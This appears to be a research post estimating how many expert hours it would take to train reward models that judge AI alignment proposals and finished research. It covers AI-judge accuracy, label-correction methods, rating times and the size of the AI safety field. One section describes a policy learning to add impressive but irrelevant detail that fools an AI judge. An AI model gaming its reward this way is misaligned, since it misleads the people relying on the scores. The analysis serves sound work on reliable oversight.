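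The AI judges' high scores should be discounted somewhat, because other AI judges produced the benchmark's labels by applying rubrics, and people then checked the labels and removed disputed cases. GPT-4.1 had also helped score some of the reports at an early stage. It did best on pairs, at 92%, but picked the best of three reports only 60% of the time. Three human annotators agreed on 63% of cases at first and on about 85% after discussion.

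Liu and colleagues found that judges are much better at comparing reports than at scoring them. When the judges scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by an average of 25 points, mainly because the scores bunched around a few values such as 80 and 85. A developer can avoid this by running a tournament, as in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, where each idea's reward is the share of the other ideas in its group that it beats. With eight ideas per request, the judge makes 28 comparisons instead of giving eight scores, which takes more computing time but no extra expert time.

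### Having people correct AI labels

An AI judge that is usually right could label everything and leave experts to correct its mistakes, but it is hard to find those mistakes without checking every label.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a language model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model learns the patterns that most of the labels share. For each pair, the method subtracts the reward model's score for the rejected answer from its score for the chosen one. A large positive gap means the label fits those patterns and is probably right, while a gap near zero or below means the label is doubtful. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends a batch of the other doubtful pairs to people. The next reward model trains on the AI labels that looked safe and on the people's labels, each repeated four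 times to give it more weight. Then the process repeats.

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's chatbot dataset, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On the Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. An AI judge rated policies trained on the resulting labels slightly better than policies trained entirely on human labels. The human labels were essential, because in a version without them, accuracy was about 75% after five rounds.

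At face value, needing only 6% to 7% of the labels is a 14- to 17-fold reduction, but the human labels were simulated. Xu and colleagues took them from existing datasets, after reversing 25% of the labels in one set and 20% in the other to agree with a reward model trained on all of them. This removed much of the noise that real experts would bring. A model could then predict about 90% of the labels, whereas real labelers on the Reddit project agreed with one another 72% of the time. The method also sends people the doubtful pairs, where real experts would probably disagree most.

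Comparing against labeling the full dataset also exaggerates the saving. HH-RLHF is so repetitive that, going by Shen and colleagues' results, labeling a random 10% to 25% of it would do nearly as well as labeling everything. Labeling 6% reduces that number of labels by a factor of about 1.7 to 4. It still takes about 9,700 labels, since there are 161,000 training pairs, and that is more than the 6,000 in the hypothetical research budget.

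### What a few hundred expert labels can calibrate

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs and experts label a random 400 of them. The 400 expert labels can be used to correct the judge's confidence. If the judge gives its preferred proposal a 90% chance of winning but experts choose that proposal only 65% of the time, the Bradley-Terry score gap should be 0.62 instead of 2.20. Multiplying the judge's score gaps by about 0.28 corrects all 10,000 pairs, assuming the judge is equally overconfident everywhere. This changes how strongly the labels favor each winner, but not which proposal wins.

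The 400 labels can also correct an average, such as how often a new policy's proposals beat the old policy's. Suppose the judge prefers the new policy in 70% of the 10,000 pairs and 72% of the 400, while the experts prefer it in 58% of the 400. The judge's two figures suggest that the 400 pairs happen to favor the new policy a little, so the corrected estimate is

58% − w × (72% − 70%)

where w is larger the more closely the judge's choices follow the experts'. With w at 0.2, the estimate is 57.6%. The experts' choices set the level and the judge only adjusts for the luck of the sample, so the judge's bias drops out. If about half the choices go each way and AI labels are plentiful, this reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of

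1 ÷ (1 − r²), where r = 2m − 1

and m is the share of pairs on which the judge and an expert make the same choice.

| How often the judge matches an expert | Reduction in expert labels |
| --- | --- |
| 61% | 1.05 times |
| 73% | 1.3 times |
| 80% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times |

At 61% agreement between experts, the accuracy ceiling is about 73%, so this unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most about 1.3. That saving is small, but the correction is the only form of amortization a project can safely apply to its test set.

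Bigger savings require training directly on the AI's labels. When experts match one another 61% of the time and an AI judge matches them 60% of the time, the noise formula implies that 10,000 of the judge's labels would be worth about 8,300 expert labels, if the judge's errors were independent from one pair to the next.

### When calibration misleads

A single model's errors are rarely independent. Suppose the judge picks the better proposal 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, which make up 85% of all pairs. In the other 15%, the weaker proposal contains impressive but irrelevant detail, and the judge picks the better one only 20% of the time. Its overall match with experts is still 60%. A reward model trained on 10,000 of these labels would learn to prefer the better proposal on ordinary pairs and the worse one wherever the detail appears, and more AI labels would only strengthen both preferences.

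Among 400 expert-labeled pairs, about 60 would be of this kind, and the judge would agree with the experts on only 36% of them. Somebody would notice this only by checking those pairs separately. The problem also grows during training, because the policy learns to add the detail. If half of all pairs contained it, the judge would agree with the experts on only 50% of pairs overall, so a calibration from the first round would no longer hold in the third.

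Liu and colleagues found examples of such errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, preferred a report with no references to one with 40 because the first had precise-looking figures, even though the judge noted that the citations might not be real. In TASTE, Baig and colleagues saw models change their predicted preference by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. Averaging over both orders fixes that error, and a panel of different judges can reduce the effect of mistakes peculiar to one model. Judging by criteria outside the rubric was the most common error Liu and colleagues found, accounting for 63.5% of the 52 they examined by hand. Every family of judge did this about equally often, so adding more judges would not remove the error, but putting the experts' criteria into the judge's instructions might.

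Popularity can stand in for quality in a similar way. A reward model pretrained on citations may prefer fashionable topics, and a few expert labels can't easily outweigh this if they are mixed in with the citation data. Added to 720,341 citation pairs, 2,000 expert labels would make up 0.3% of the training data, or about 1% if each appeared four times. Training on the citations first and the expert labels afterwards is better. Even then, the expert labels won't correct the bias if the experts also favor fashionable topics. The model would match their judgments well, and nothing in the data would show that an unfashionable idea deserved a higher score.

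A rubric can also fail in a subtler way, by omitting something that matters. Suppose a rubric covers everything except whether the problem is important, and two plans each meet eight of its ten items. The plans tie, but 80% of experts might prefer the one that addresses the more important problem. Asking experts whether each plan meets each item would not expose the omission, since they might agree with the AI judge on all ten. Experts therefore also need to state an overall preference before they see the rubric.

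### A savings factor for planning

Nobody has measured how much amortization reduces the number of labels needed from alignment experts, so any reduction factor is an assumption. A reasonable central value is 2, with a pessimistic case of 1 and an optimistic case of 4. The optimistic value comes from the *RLTHF* results after allowing for redundancy in the data. The central value is lower because real experts are noisier than the simulated ones, and because the AI judges that would supply the other labels currently do poorly on alignment proposals. The estimate includes no additional reduction from pretraining on citations or reviews until someone has tested it on alignment labels. It should include a reduction from rubrics for the parts of quality they cover, so the factor could be larger for experimental design and close to 1 for the choice of problems.

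Multiplying this factor by the 1.5 assumed for active learning gives 3, but Xu and colleagues' result already includes the benefit of choosing which pairs people label. A combined factor of about 2.5, within a range of 1 to 5, is safer and would cut the hypothetical 6,000 training comparisons to 2,400.

Each method needs a check before a project relies on it.

| Method | What experts still do | Check |
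| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining on citations or reviews | Label alignment pairs for fine-tuning | Before fine-tuning, test the model on 400 expert-labeled pairs, where accuracy below about 55% can't be told from guessing |
| Rubrics | Review a sample of items and add missing criteria | Take pairs whose rubric scores differ clearly and see whether experts prefer the higher-scoring plan without seeing the rubric |
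| AI labels corrected by people | Label the doubtful pairs | Have experts also label a random sample of the pairs that looked safe |
| AI judges | Supply the criteria and a random set of labels | Measure the match with experts separately for different kinds of proposal, and again in every round |

The check on the safe-looking pairs is the easiest to neglect. Xu and colleagues had people look at less than 0.1% of the data for this purpose, which would be fewer than ten pairs in a set of 10,000. Checking 200 pairs gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, small enough to tell whether experts agree with the AI's labels 75% of the time or only 60%.

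One random set of expert-labeled pairs can serve all four checks, because each check compares different predictions with the same expert choices. The developers should hold back part of the set for the final test. If they use every pair to decide which judge or rubric to keep, the measured accuracy of their choice will be too high.

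## Turning label counts into expert hours

Checking an AI judge against 400 expert-labeled pairs would take about 25 hours if the experts judged short ideas and about 2,000 hours if they judged finished studies. A label count is therefore a poor guide to expert time until someone has timed the judgments.

Experts spend their time reading and rating outputs, so it is safer to count ratings than comparisons. If an expert rates k outputs written for the same question, the ratings give k − 1 consecutive comparisons, so

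ratings needed = comparisons needed × k ÷ (k − 1)

With five outputs per question, 400 comparisons take 500 ratings. With two, they take 800. The estimates below assume five.

### How long one judgment takes

The best timing data for short ideas comes from Bao and colleagues, whose survey took scientists 15 minutes on average. The survey included five hypotheses, three practice questions and a check of the AI's summary of the scientist's paper, so judging each hypothesis took less than three minutes on average. The 5,259 scientists with usable data spent about 1,300 hours in total.

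Most experts would be slower than the scientists who rated hypotheses for Bao and colleagues. Each hypothesis was typically one to three sentences long and extended a paper the scientist had written, and Bao and colleagues dropped ratings from anyone who remembered only part of the paper. An alignment researcher rating ideas for someone else's question has to read the question and its literature first. Two PhD researchers did this for 400 requests in a study by Gu and colleagues, who call such rating time-consuming but don't report how long it took.

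In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 79 language-technology researchers wrote 298 reviews of research proposals from people and from an AI system. A review took 31.7 minutes on average, ranging from 5 to 120. The AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words, which takes about six minutes to read at 200 words a minute. The reviewers spent the rest of the time thinking, checking the literature (80 reviews linked to existing papers to show that an idea wasn't new) and writing about 230 words of comments. A project that needs only ratings could skip the comments, so 20 to 25 minutes per review might be enough.

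Goel and colleagues allowed experts a similar amount of time, 45 minutes, to compare two plans of at most 750 words on five criteria and then check them against a rubric. They did not measure how long the experts took. They ran the study only once because of the money and time it required.

*TASTE* gave its researchers six minutes per proposal, about the time it takes just to read one of the AI proposals that Si and colleagues used. Their 540 initial ratings took about 54 hours and yielded 92 reliable pairs, or 35 minutes per pair, not counting discussions. At half an hour per rating and five proposals per question, an ordinary comparison takes 37.5 minutes. Discarding unreliable judgments offset much of the time *TASTE* saved by rating quickly.

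Timings for judging finished research are harder to find. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent about three hours per paper checking human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They judged whether each criticism was sound, then compared whole reviews, but they did not score the research itself. Someone judging an AI-produced study would also have to look at its code and run records. Four hours per study is therefore an assumption, and a full day would also be reasonable.

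### The grid

Multiplying three rating counts by three times per rating gives the range of possible costs in expert hours.

| Ratings | 3 minutes (short idea) | 30 minutes (proposal) | 4 hours (finished study) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 100 (measured, in separate studies) | 1,000 (time measured, count extrapolated) | 8,000 (assumed) |
| 20,000 | 1,000 (measured, in one study) | 10,000 (time measured, count extrapolated) | 80,000 (assumed) |
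| 200,000 | 10,000 (assumed) | 100,000 (time measured, count assumed) | 800,000 (assumed) |

The largest cell is 8,000 times the smallest because the count varies by a factor of 100 and the time by a factor of 80. Only the cell for 20,000 ratings at three minutes is close to what a single project has done, with Bao and colleagues collecting 25,139 ratings. The cell for 2,000 ratings at three minutes combines Gu and colleagues' count with Bao and colleagues' timing. The 10,000 hours in the center cell use a measured time for proposals, but no project has trained a reward model on close to 20,000 expert ratings of proposals.

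The grid leaves out time spent on discarded ratings. Bao and colleagues excluded 22.1% of responses as low quality. If an alignment project discarded the same share, and those ratings took as long as the others, it would need 28% more hours for the same number of usable labels. Individually recruited experts would probably be more careful than people answering an emailed survey, so the cases below don't include this increase.

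### Three cases

The formula for expert hours starts with a label count, corrects it for noise and repeated rounds, reduces it for selection and amortization, and adds a test set. The counts in Bao et al. and Gu et al. already reflect their raters' noise, so the noise correction covers only the difference in agreement between those raters and the new ones.

| | One researcher's ranking of ideas | Field-wide model of alignment proposals | Model that judges finished alignment research |
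| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings for a first model | 1,600 (measured) | 18,750 (extrapolated) | 18,750 (assumed) |
| Noise correction | × 1 | × 1.6 | × 1 |
| Rounds | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Active selection | ÷ 1 | ÷ 1.5 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Amortization, after overlap with selection | ÷ 1 | ÷ 1.67 | ÷ 1.67 |
| Training ratings | 1,600 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Test ratings | 800 | 1,875 | 1,875 |
| Time per rating | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
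| Total hours | 120 | 12,900 | 127,500 |

The ranking model for one researcher copies Gu and colleagues' setup, so it needs no noise correction. It also needs no further rounds, because it only sorts ideas and no policy trains on its scores. The 800 test ratings are twice what Gu and colleagues used, because a fair measurement needs another 80 requests not used to train or choose the model. Gu and colleagues chose the final version of each reward model partly by its accuracy on 80 validation requests and then reported its accuracy on the same requests, so their 77% and 80% are probably a little too high.

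At three minutes per idea, the total is 120 hours, which one person could finish in about six months at an hour every working day. If the unfamiliar literature raised the time to ten minutes per idea, the total would be 400 hours.

A researcher may want to use a reward model to train a policy as well as to rank ideas. Gu and colleagues compared the two uses with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of their AI raters. Terra preferred the trained policy's idea 60 times out of 76 to the idea that the reward model picked from eight written by the untrained policy. It preferred the trained policy's idea just as often to a single idea from the untrained policy, so picking from eight had no visible advantage. Training the policy took no extra ratings, and another round the size of the first would bring the total from 120 hours to 200.

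For alignment proposals, the starting count comes from Bao and colleagues, who trained on at most 14,880 pairs. With five outputs per question, 15,000 pairs take 18,750 ratings. The noise formula multiplies the labels needed by 7.4 at 57% agreement, the rate among the computer scientists who judged proposals in *Ideation Arena*, and by 4.5 at 61%, the rate among conference reviewers. The correction of 1.6 is the ratio of those two multipliers. It assumes that Bao and colleagues' scientists would have agreed with other scientists as often as conference reviewers agree with each other. Nobody measured this, because each scientist rated hypotheses about their own paper. Using the full 7.4 would count the noise in their ratings twice and raise the total from 12,900 hours to about 56,000.

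One reviewer predicts another with 61% accuracy, and the test set is large enough to show that a model with a true accuracy of 65% does better. Without savings from selection or amortization, proposals would take about 31,000 expert hours in total.

The case for finished research uses the same starting count for lack of a better one. Its noise correction is 1 because the 61% agreement rate comes from reviewers of finished papers. Its multiplier is four because finished studies can differ in code, data and results as well as text, so the policy's outputs will probably change more between rounds. The test set alone would take 7,500 hours. A developer could cut it to 500 ratings, or 2,000 hours, but would then know the model's accuracy only to within about five percentage points either way.

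Si and colleagues paid $25 per review, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, the proposal model would cost about $610,000 and the model for finished research about $6 million. These are modest sums for a large AI company, so the number of qualified people is more likely than money to be the limit.

### Which factor matters most

The table shows how the 12,900 hours for alignment proposals change when one factor varies and the others stay fixed.

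| Factor | Range | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings for a first model | 2,000 to 200,000 | 2,200 to 129,000 |
| Time per rating | 6 minutes to 1 hour | 2,600 to 25,900 |
| Rounds | 1 to 6 | 6,900 to 36,900 |
| Noise correction | 1 to 3.7 | 8,400 to 28,700 |
| Amortization | 3.3 to 1 | 6,900 to 20,900 |
| Active selection | 2 to 1 | 9,900 to 18,900 |
| Test ratings | 500 to 7,500 | 12,250 to 15,750 |

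The number of ratings needed for a first model adds far more uncertainty to the total than any other factor. This is partly because nobody knows how accurate a research reward model has to be, and each extra point of accuracy takes more ratings than the last. If the ranges for all the factors except the test set are independent and each has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 18 in either direction. Knowing the first-model count exactly would reduce that factor to about 6, while knowing the exact saving from active selection would hardly change it.

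Time and noise are probably not independent, because experts who hurry agree less. Under the noise formula, hurrying can still reduce the total hours. With *TASTE*'s six minutes per proposal and its 53% agreement before discussion (a noise correction of 3.7), the proposal model would take about 5,700 hours, less than half the central estimate. The total falls because an expert can give five hurried ratings in the time one careful rating takes, which more than makes up for the added noise.

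That result depends on two assumptions that may well be false. The first is that disagreement is random error, but hurried readers may all prefer the more polished proposal. The second is that 53% is better than chance, but it is so close to 50% that the true rate could be no better than chance, and then the ratings would be worthless however quickly experts made them. Half an hour is the safer figure until someone shows that hurried experts make the same choices as careful ones.

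### A pilot to replace the assumptions

A pilot can measure the first-model count, the time per rating and the agreement between experts. For example, the policy could write five proposals for each of 400 alignment questions. One expert would rate each set of five, and a second expert would independently rate the sets for 80 of the questions. That makes 2,400 ratings, with 320 consecutive comparisons rated twice. At half an hour each, the ratings would take 1,200 hours, about a tenth of the central estimate, and could later serve as training data.

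The rating software should record when an expert opens the question and when they finish each proposal, because the time for a set has two parts:

time per set = reading the question and its literature + k × time per proposal

If the question takes 50 minutes and each proposal 20 (invented numbers), a set of five takes 150 minutes, or 37.5 per consecutive comparison. A set of two takes 90 minutes for one comparison, and a set of ten takes 250 minutes, or about 28 per comparison. Experts may become careless by the tenth proposal, but the pilot would show whether larger sets are worth using. The average time will be easy to measure. Times in Si and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of 16.8 minutes, so 300 ratings would give an average with a standard error of about one minute. Differences between experts add to that error, which is a reason to use at least a dozen experts.

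The developers then train the reward model on 400, 800 and 1,600 ratings and measure its accuracy at each size. To get the most from the data, they can hold out 80 questions at a time, train on the other 320, and rotate until every question has served once as a test. That uses computing time but no more expert time, and gives 1,600 test comparisons instead of 320. If accuracy rises by about the same amount with each doubling, then

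ratings needed = 1,600 × 2^(accuracy still missing ÷ gain per doubling)

For example, suppose accuracy is 56%, 59% and 62% at the three sizes, and the target is 68%. At three points per doubling, the remaining six points take two more doublings, so the first model needs 6,400 ratings.

That estimate has a large error. With 1,600 test comparisons, the standard error is about 1.2 points for the 62% and, if the smallest and largest models disagree on 30% of pairs, about 0.7 points for the gain per doubling. The 95% range for the number of ratings is then about 3,400 to 25,000. It extends further upward because a slightly flatter curve takes many more doublings to reach the target. The range is still much narrower than 2,000 to 200,000. Together with the measured time and agreement, it would reduce the uncertainty in total hours from a factor of 18 to a factor of 4 to 5. Most of the remaining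 uncertainty would come from the number of rounds and the savings from amortization, which a single round of labeling can't measure.

These figures don't account for the risk that the straight-line assumption is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues' reward models gained only about 1.1 points per doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 labels, after much faster early gains. If the gain in the example fell from three points per doubling to 1.5 after the pilot, the model would need 25,600 ratings instead of 6,400. The developers should therefore extrapolate by no more than two doublings at a time and refit the curve as new ratings arrive.

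The 320 comparisons that two experts rated show whether the target accuracy is possible. They don't go into this calculation, because the learning curve already includes the noise in these experts' ratings. If the experts agree on 61% of the comparisons, the 95% interval for agreement is 56% to 66%, and the noise formula puts a perfect model's accuracy between 67% and 79%. A target of 68% is then probably achievable, but 75% might not be, however many ratings are collected.

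If the pilot found that the first model needed 6,400 ratings at 25 minutes each, two rounds with a combined 2.5-fold saving would take 5,120 training ratings. Adding 1,875 test ratings would bring the total to about 2,900 hours instead of 12,900. If accuracy instead stayed near 50% at all three sizes, the project could not extrapolate from the curve. It should then try longer reading times, clearer instructions or a stronger base model on a few more questions before asking experts for thousands of ratings.

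## How many alignment-expert hours are available

The central estimate for a reward model of alignment proposals is 12,900 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. The raters would have to come from a small field whose size nobody knows exactly.

### Counting the field

McAleese reports two headcounts of people working on AI safety in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. The 2022 count was about 400, roughly 300 of them in technical research. The September 2025 count was about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. The unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

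McAleese made both counts by listing the organizations in the field and estimating how many people at each worked on safety, mostly from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The 2022 estimate for technical work was 277 people, within a range of 99 to 558, and about 80 of them belonged to none of the listed organizations. The 2025 list has 68 active technical groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. It leaves out most independent researchers. It also includes several groups that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the first list, so the field may have grown more slowly than the doubling suggests.

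Most critics of the 2025 count said it was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that it covers only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, so it misses academics who do the same work under another name. He also thought it missed many Chinese groups, and put his own center at 18 technical researchers, not 10. Another reader noticed that the second count had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true present figure might also be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. Other errors made the count too high. For example, an early version listed one research group twice.

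Wider definitions give much larger numbers. The careers organization 80,000 Hours estimates "several thousand people", including researchers at AI companies and universities, according to the online reference page *Safety Research & Resources*. Many of them presumably work on safety only part of the time, so 3,000 people might amount to 1,500 FTEs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, estimates that more than 500 FTEs work "in some sense" on improving the behavior of finished models, mostly in the companies' post-training teams. Few of those people would be obvious choices to judge a proposal on detecting deception.

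The survey also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, it is more than three times the 90 that McAleese's list gives for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together.

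Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. The 2025 figures imply growth of 21% a year, which would bring technical FTEs to about 730 by September 2026. Hiring demand is rising faster. LinkedIn reports that it rose 91% in a year for AI safety jobs, according to *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*, an October 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. But hiring demand doesn't show how many experts are available to rate proposals, so 600 is the safer starting point.

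At about 1,800 working hours a year, 600 FTEs work 1.08 million hours. One percent of that is 10,800 hours, or 18 hours per person, and 5% is 54,000 hours, or 90 hours per person. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a two-day meeting of more than 300 researchers. At eight hours a day, that is about 4,800 hours, more than a third of what the proposal model needs.

### Who could actually rate

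Not all 600 people could rate alignment proposals, because some run training programs, test models for dangerous capabilities or work on the security of AI products. The organizations behind three training and research hubs (MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety) account for 48 of the FTEs. Most researchers could still judge some proposals, since whoever collects labels for a field-wide model can match proposals to specialties, for example by giving interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers. A reasonable assumption is that two thirds of the 600 could rate proposals, with a range of one half to nine tenths.

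Requiring experience reduces the number further. If the field has grown by 21% a year and nobody has left, 68% of its current members have at least two years' experience and 39% have at least five. Both figures are probably too high, since people do leave and the count assumes that every organization has had its current staff since it was founded. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the fellowship places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort. One hundred is a sixth of 600, though plenty of experienced researchers don't mentor there. The assumed share of people with enough experience is 40%, with a range from one sixth to 68%.

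The share of researchers who would agree to take part is the hardest number to estimate. Only about one in 21 of the scientists Bao and colleagues emailed gave usable answers to a 15-minute survey. A personal request with payment should do better, especially if the researchers believe in the project, but 90 hours a year is a much bigger request. I assume that a quarter would agree, with a range of 10% to 50%.

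Contracts may bar staff at one AI company from rating for another, because the ratings would help train a competitor's model. The four companies employ 90 of the roughly 620 people in one version of the 2025 list, so losing all of them would remove about 15%. A project run by one of the companies would lose fewer, because it would keep its own staff. If the companies employ 300 safety researchers instead of 90, the field would total about 830 people, and they would make up over a third of it. This discount therefore leaves 85% of the field, with a range of 60% to 95%.

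| Step | Share kept | Range | People left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical AI safety FTEs, 2025 | | | 600 (estimated) |
| Can judge some of the proposals | 67% | 50% to 90% | 400 |
| Senior enough | 40% | 17% to 68% | 160 |
| Willing | 25% | 10% to 50% | 40 |
| Free to rate for the project | 85% | 60% to 95% | 34 |

All four shares are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. It ranges from three people, if every share is at the bottom of its range, to about 170, if every share is at the top, though neither extreme is likely. The true number may also be below 34, because senior people are probably busier and more often employed by the companies.

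The last discount is for items that need more than one rater, because a second rating takes time without adding a new item. Rating only the test items twice raises the proposal model's total from 12,900 hours to about 13,900. Having two experts rate everything would take nearly 26,000 hours, and second ratings are a poor use of time for training data.

### A subfield with 30 qualified people

A project might want a reward model for only one subfield, such as extracting information from a model's internal activity that is missing from its outputs. Arb Research estimates that 20 to 40 FTEs work on this, with a midpoint of 30. The estimate is rough because the survey spent only about two hours on each topic. If all 30 are qualified and senior enough, they work a combined 54,000 hours a year, of which 1% is 540 hours and 5% is 2,700.

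If half of them agree to rate and 85% of those are free to, 13 people remain. At 5% of their time, or about two hours a week, they supply 1,170 hours a year, nearly the 1,200 hours that the pilot of 2,400 proposal ratings would take. If only a quarter agree, about six people remain and the pilot takes more than two years. Each person then also supplies about a sixth of the labels, so one person's unusual taste can noticeably change what the model learns.

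Supplying the full 13,900 hours would take 13 people about 60% of their time for a year, which is not feasible for active researchers. A narrow subject probably needs fewer labels. If the pilot supported the lower estimate of 2,900 hours, the same 13 people could supply them in about two and a half years at 5% of their time, though the research questions may have changed by then.

Smaller subfields couldn't support a reward model of their own. Arb Research estimates that several theoretical topics have 1 to 10 FTEs each. Ten people could still give 15 comparisons each, as the quantum-algorithm researchers did for Fan and colleagues. With two proposals per comparison and half an hour per proposal, that would take 150 hours, less than 1% of their combined working year. Someone would first have to build a prior for alignment proposals, though.

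### Which of the three cases fit

The table compares the three worked cases with the supply, with test ratings for the two larger models done twice.

| Model | Hours | Share of 600 FTEs' year | Load on the people rating | Fits within |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One researcher's ranking of ideas | 120 | 0.01% | One person, 7% of a year | 1% |
| Alignment proposals | 13,900 | 1.3% | 34 people, 23% of a year each | 5% |
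| Finished alignment research | 135,000 | 12.5% | 34 people, 2.2 years each | Neither |

The proposal model seems to need a manageable share of the field's time, but too much time from the people who would do the rating. At 5% of their time, 34 people supply about 3,060 hours a year, so the model would take four and a half years. With 170 raters it would take less than a year. Because the estimate of its hours has an 18-fold uncertainty, the model could take anywhere from 0.07% to 23% of the field's working hours in a year. If the pilot reduced the total to 2,900 hours, 34 people could supply it in one year at just under 5% of their time.

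Labeling finished research would take more expert hours than are available under any of the assumptions about who could rate. Even if the field had 1,200 FTEs, the labeling would take more than 6% of everyone's year.

Hiring full-time raters would get around the limit on each person's time, but it would take about eight people away from research for a year. Segye Ilbo reports that Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or $194 to $278 an hour. That is four to six times what Si and colleagues paid their reviewers. At those rates, the proposal model would cost $2.7 million to $3.9 million and the model for finished research $26 million to $38 million, before stock and overheads.

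### If graduates or other machine-learning researchers may rate

The supply changes most if the project accepts less experienced raters. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from AI safety research programs in 2026. It also suggests that junior researchers are less likely to be in short supply than the rest of the pipeline, so the field loses less when they spend an hour labeling than when a mentor does.

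If half of 2,000 graduates work on technical topics and a quarter of those agree to rate, 250 people would be available, seven times as many as in the senior pool. Contracts should affect fewer of them. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, finds that most of those working in AI safety are at nonprofits, although its author produced the results quickly and calls them directional.

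The graduates' ratings would probably be noisier. If they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, as *TASTE*'s researchers did before discussion, the project would need about 2.3 times as many training ratings as in the central estimate. That would take about 27,600 hours, or 110 hours per graduate, which is 6% of a working year.

Senior researchers would still rate the test set, so that the project could check whether a model trained on junior opinion predicts senior opinion. Their ratings would also show whether graduates as a group have preferences that senior researchers don't share, such as for the topics their programs taught. Rating the test set twice takes 1,875 hours, or 55 hours for each of the 34 senior researchers, about 3% of their year. On these assumptions the proposal model becomes feasible within a year or so.

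Machine learning researchers in other areas are a much larger pool, which a rough 2022 estimate put at more than 100,000. If they responded at the same rate as the scientists Bao and colleagues surveyed, about 4,700 would take part, and each would have to give two and a half hours to supply the 12,000 hours needed to train the proposal model. That is ten times as long as the survey took, so the response rate would probably be lower.

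Outsiders would help most with finished research, because checking a study's code and data is ordinary machine-learning work. Suppose they spent three of the four hours on each study and wrote a report, and an alignment researcher spent the last hour judging what the result means. Alignment researchers' share would fall from 135,000 hours to about 34,000, or 3% of the field's time. Each of the 34 senior raters would still need more than half a year, so this would work only with a larger pool of raters.

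Labeling work is harder to divide between outsiders and alignment researchers for proposals. Outsiders can judge whether an experiment has a proper control, but even alignment researchers disagree about whether a problem matters for the safety of future systems. A project could have outsiders rate experimental design and alignment researchers rate importance, but it would have to collect the two as separate scores.

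### Whether rating is a good use of scarce time

Rating can be worth experts' time because one judgment can affect many later outputs. The proposal model's 13,900 hours are 7.7 researcher-years. The trained policy would make up for that time if it added 1.3% to the output of a 600-person field for one year. If senior researchers' hours are worth three times the average, it would have to add about 4%. Both are modest gains for a tool that the whole field could use.

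The reward model could also make up for the time spent on ratings by reducing how much people have to read. Suppose a policy writes 16 proposals for each question and somebody has to find the best one. An expert needs eight hours to read all 16, but only half an hour to read the reward model's choice. This saves 7.5 hours per question, so the time saved would match the time spent on ratings after about 1,850 questions, provided that the model chooses about as well as the expert would have. Few research groups ask that many questions in a year, but a company running automated researchers might.

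For either argument to hold, a slow, careful review has to confirm that the policy's research is better. The labels also have to stay useful when the developer replaces the base model. If a new model needs a new set every year, experts have to spend those hours again each year, and the policy's benefits have to justify them within that year. People also have to use the policy's output. If a better policy only produces more proposals than people can read or carry out, the bottleneck will have moved to the experts who supplied the ratings.

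The first argument against using these experts as raters is that rating would take time from their mentoring and research. According to a review cited in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, the field is short of senior mentors. If we assume that supervising one fellow takes 50 hours, 13,900 hours would cover about 280 fellows, more than two MATS cohorts. Those fellows might do research for decades, whereas a reward model may be obsolete in two years. Senior researchers also choose the field's questions, and if a few of them account for most of its progress, spending 23% of their year on rating would reduce the field's output by far more than 1.3%.

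This argument is strongest if general AI models will soon judge research well without field-specific labels. The models tested on *TASTE* did badly, but the best one improved with longer reasoning, so waiting a year could save much of the experts' time. The argument is also strong if the most useful automated research is the kind that a benchmark can score, as in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments. And if experts' opinions on conceptual questions are as unreliable as Bowkis and colleagues fear, the time would be better spent finding ways to check the answers.

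Some of the hours need not come out of research time. An estimated 30 to 60 people work as grantmakers in AI safety, and part of their job is deciding which proposals to fund. If 45 of them spent a fifth of their year reading proposals (an assumed share), they would already spend 16,200 hours a year on judgments much like preference labels. Recording an overall rating for each proposal would take a few extra minutes. The labels would be flawed because grantmakers also judge the applicant, the budget and the fit with other grants. Applicants would also have to consent. Still, a project could train a first model on these records and keep the 34 senior raters for the test set and the later rounds.
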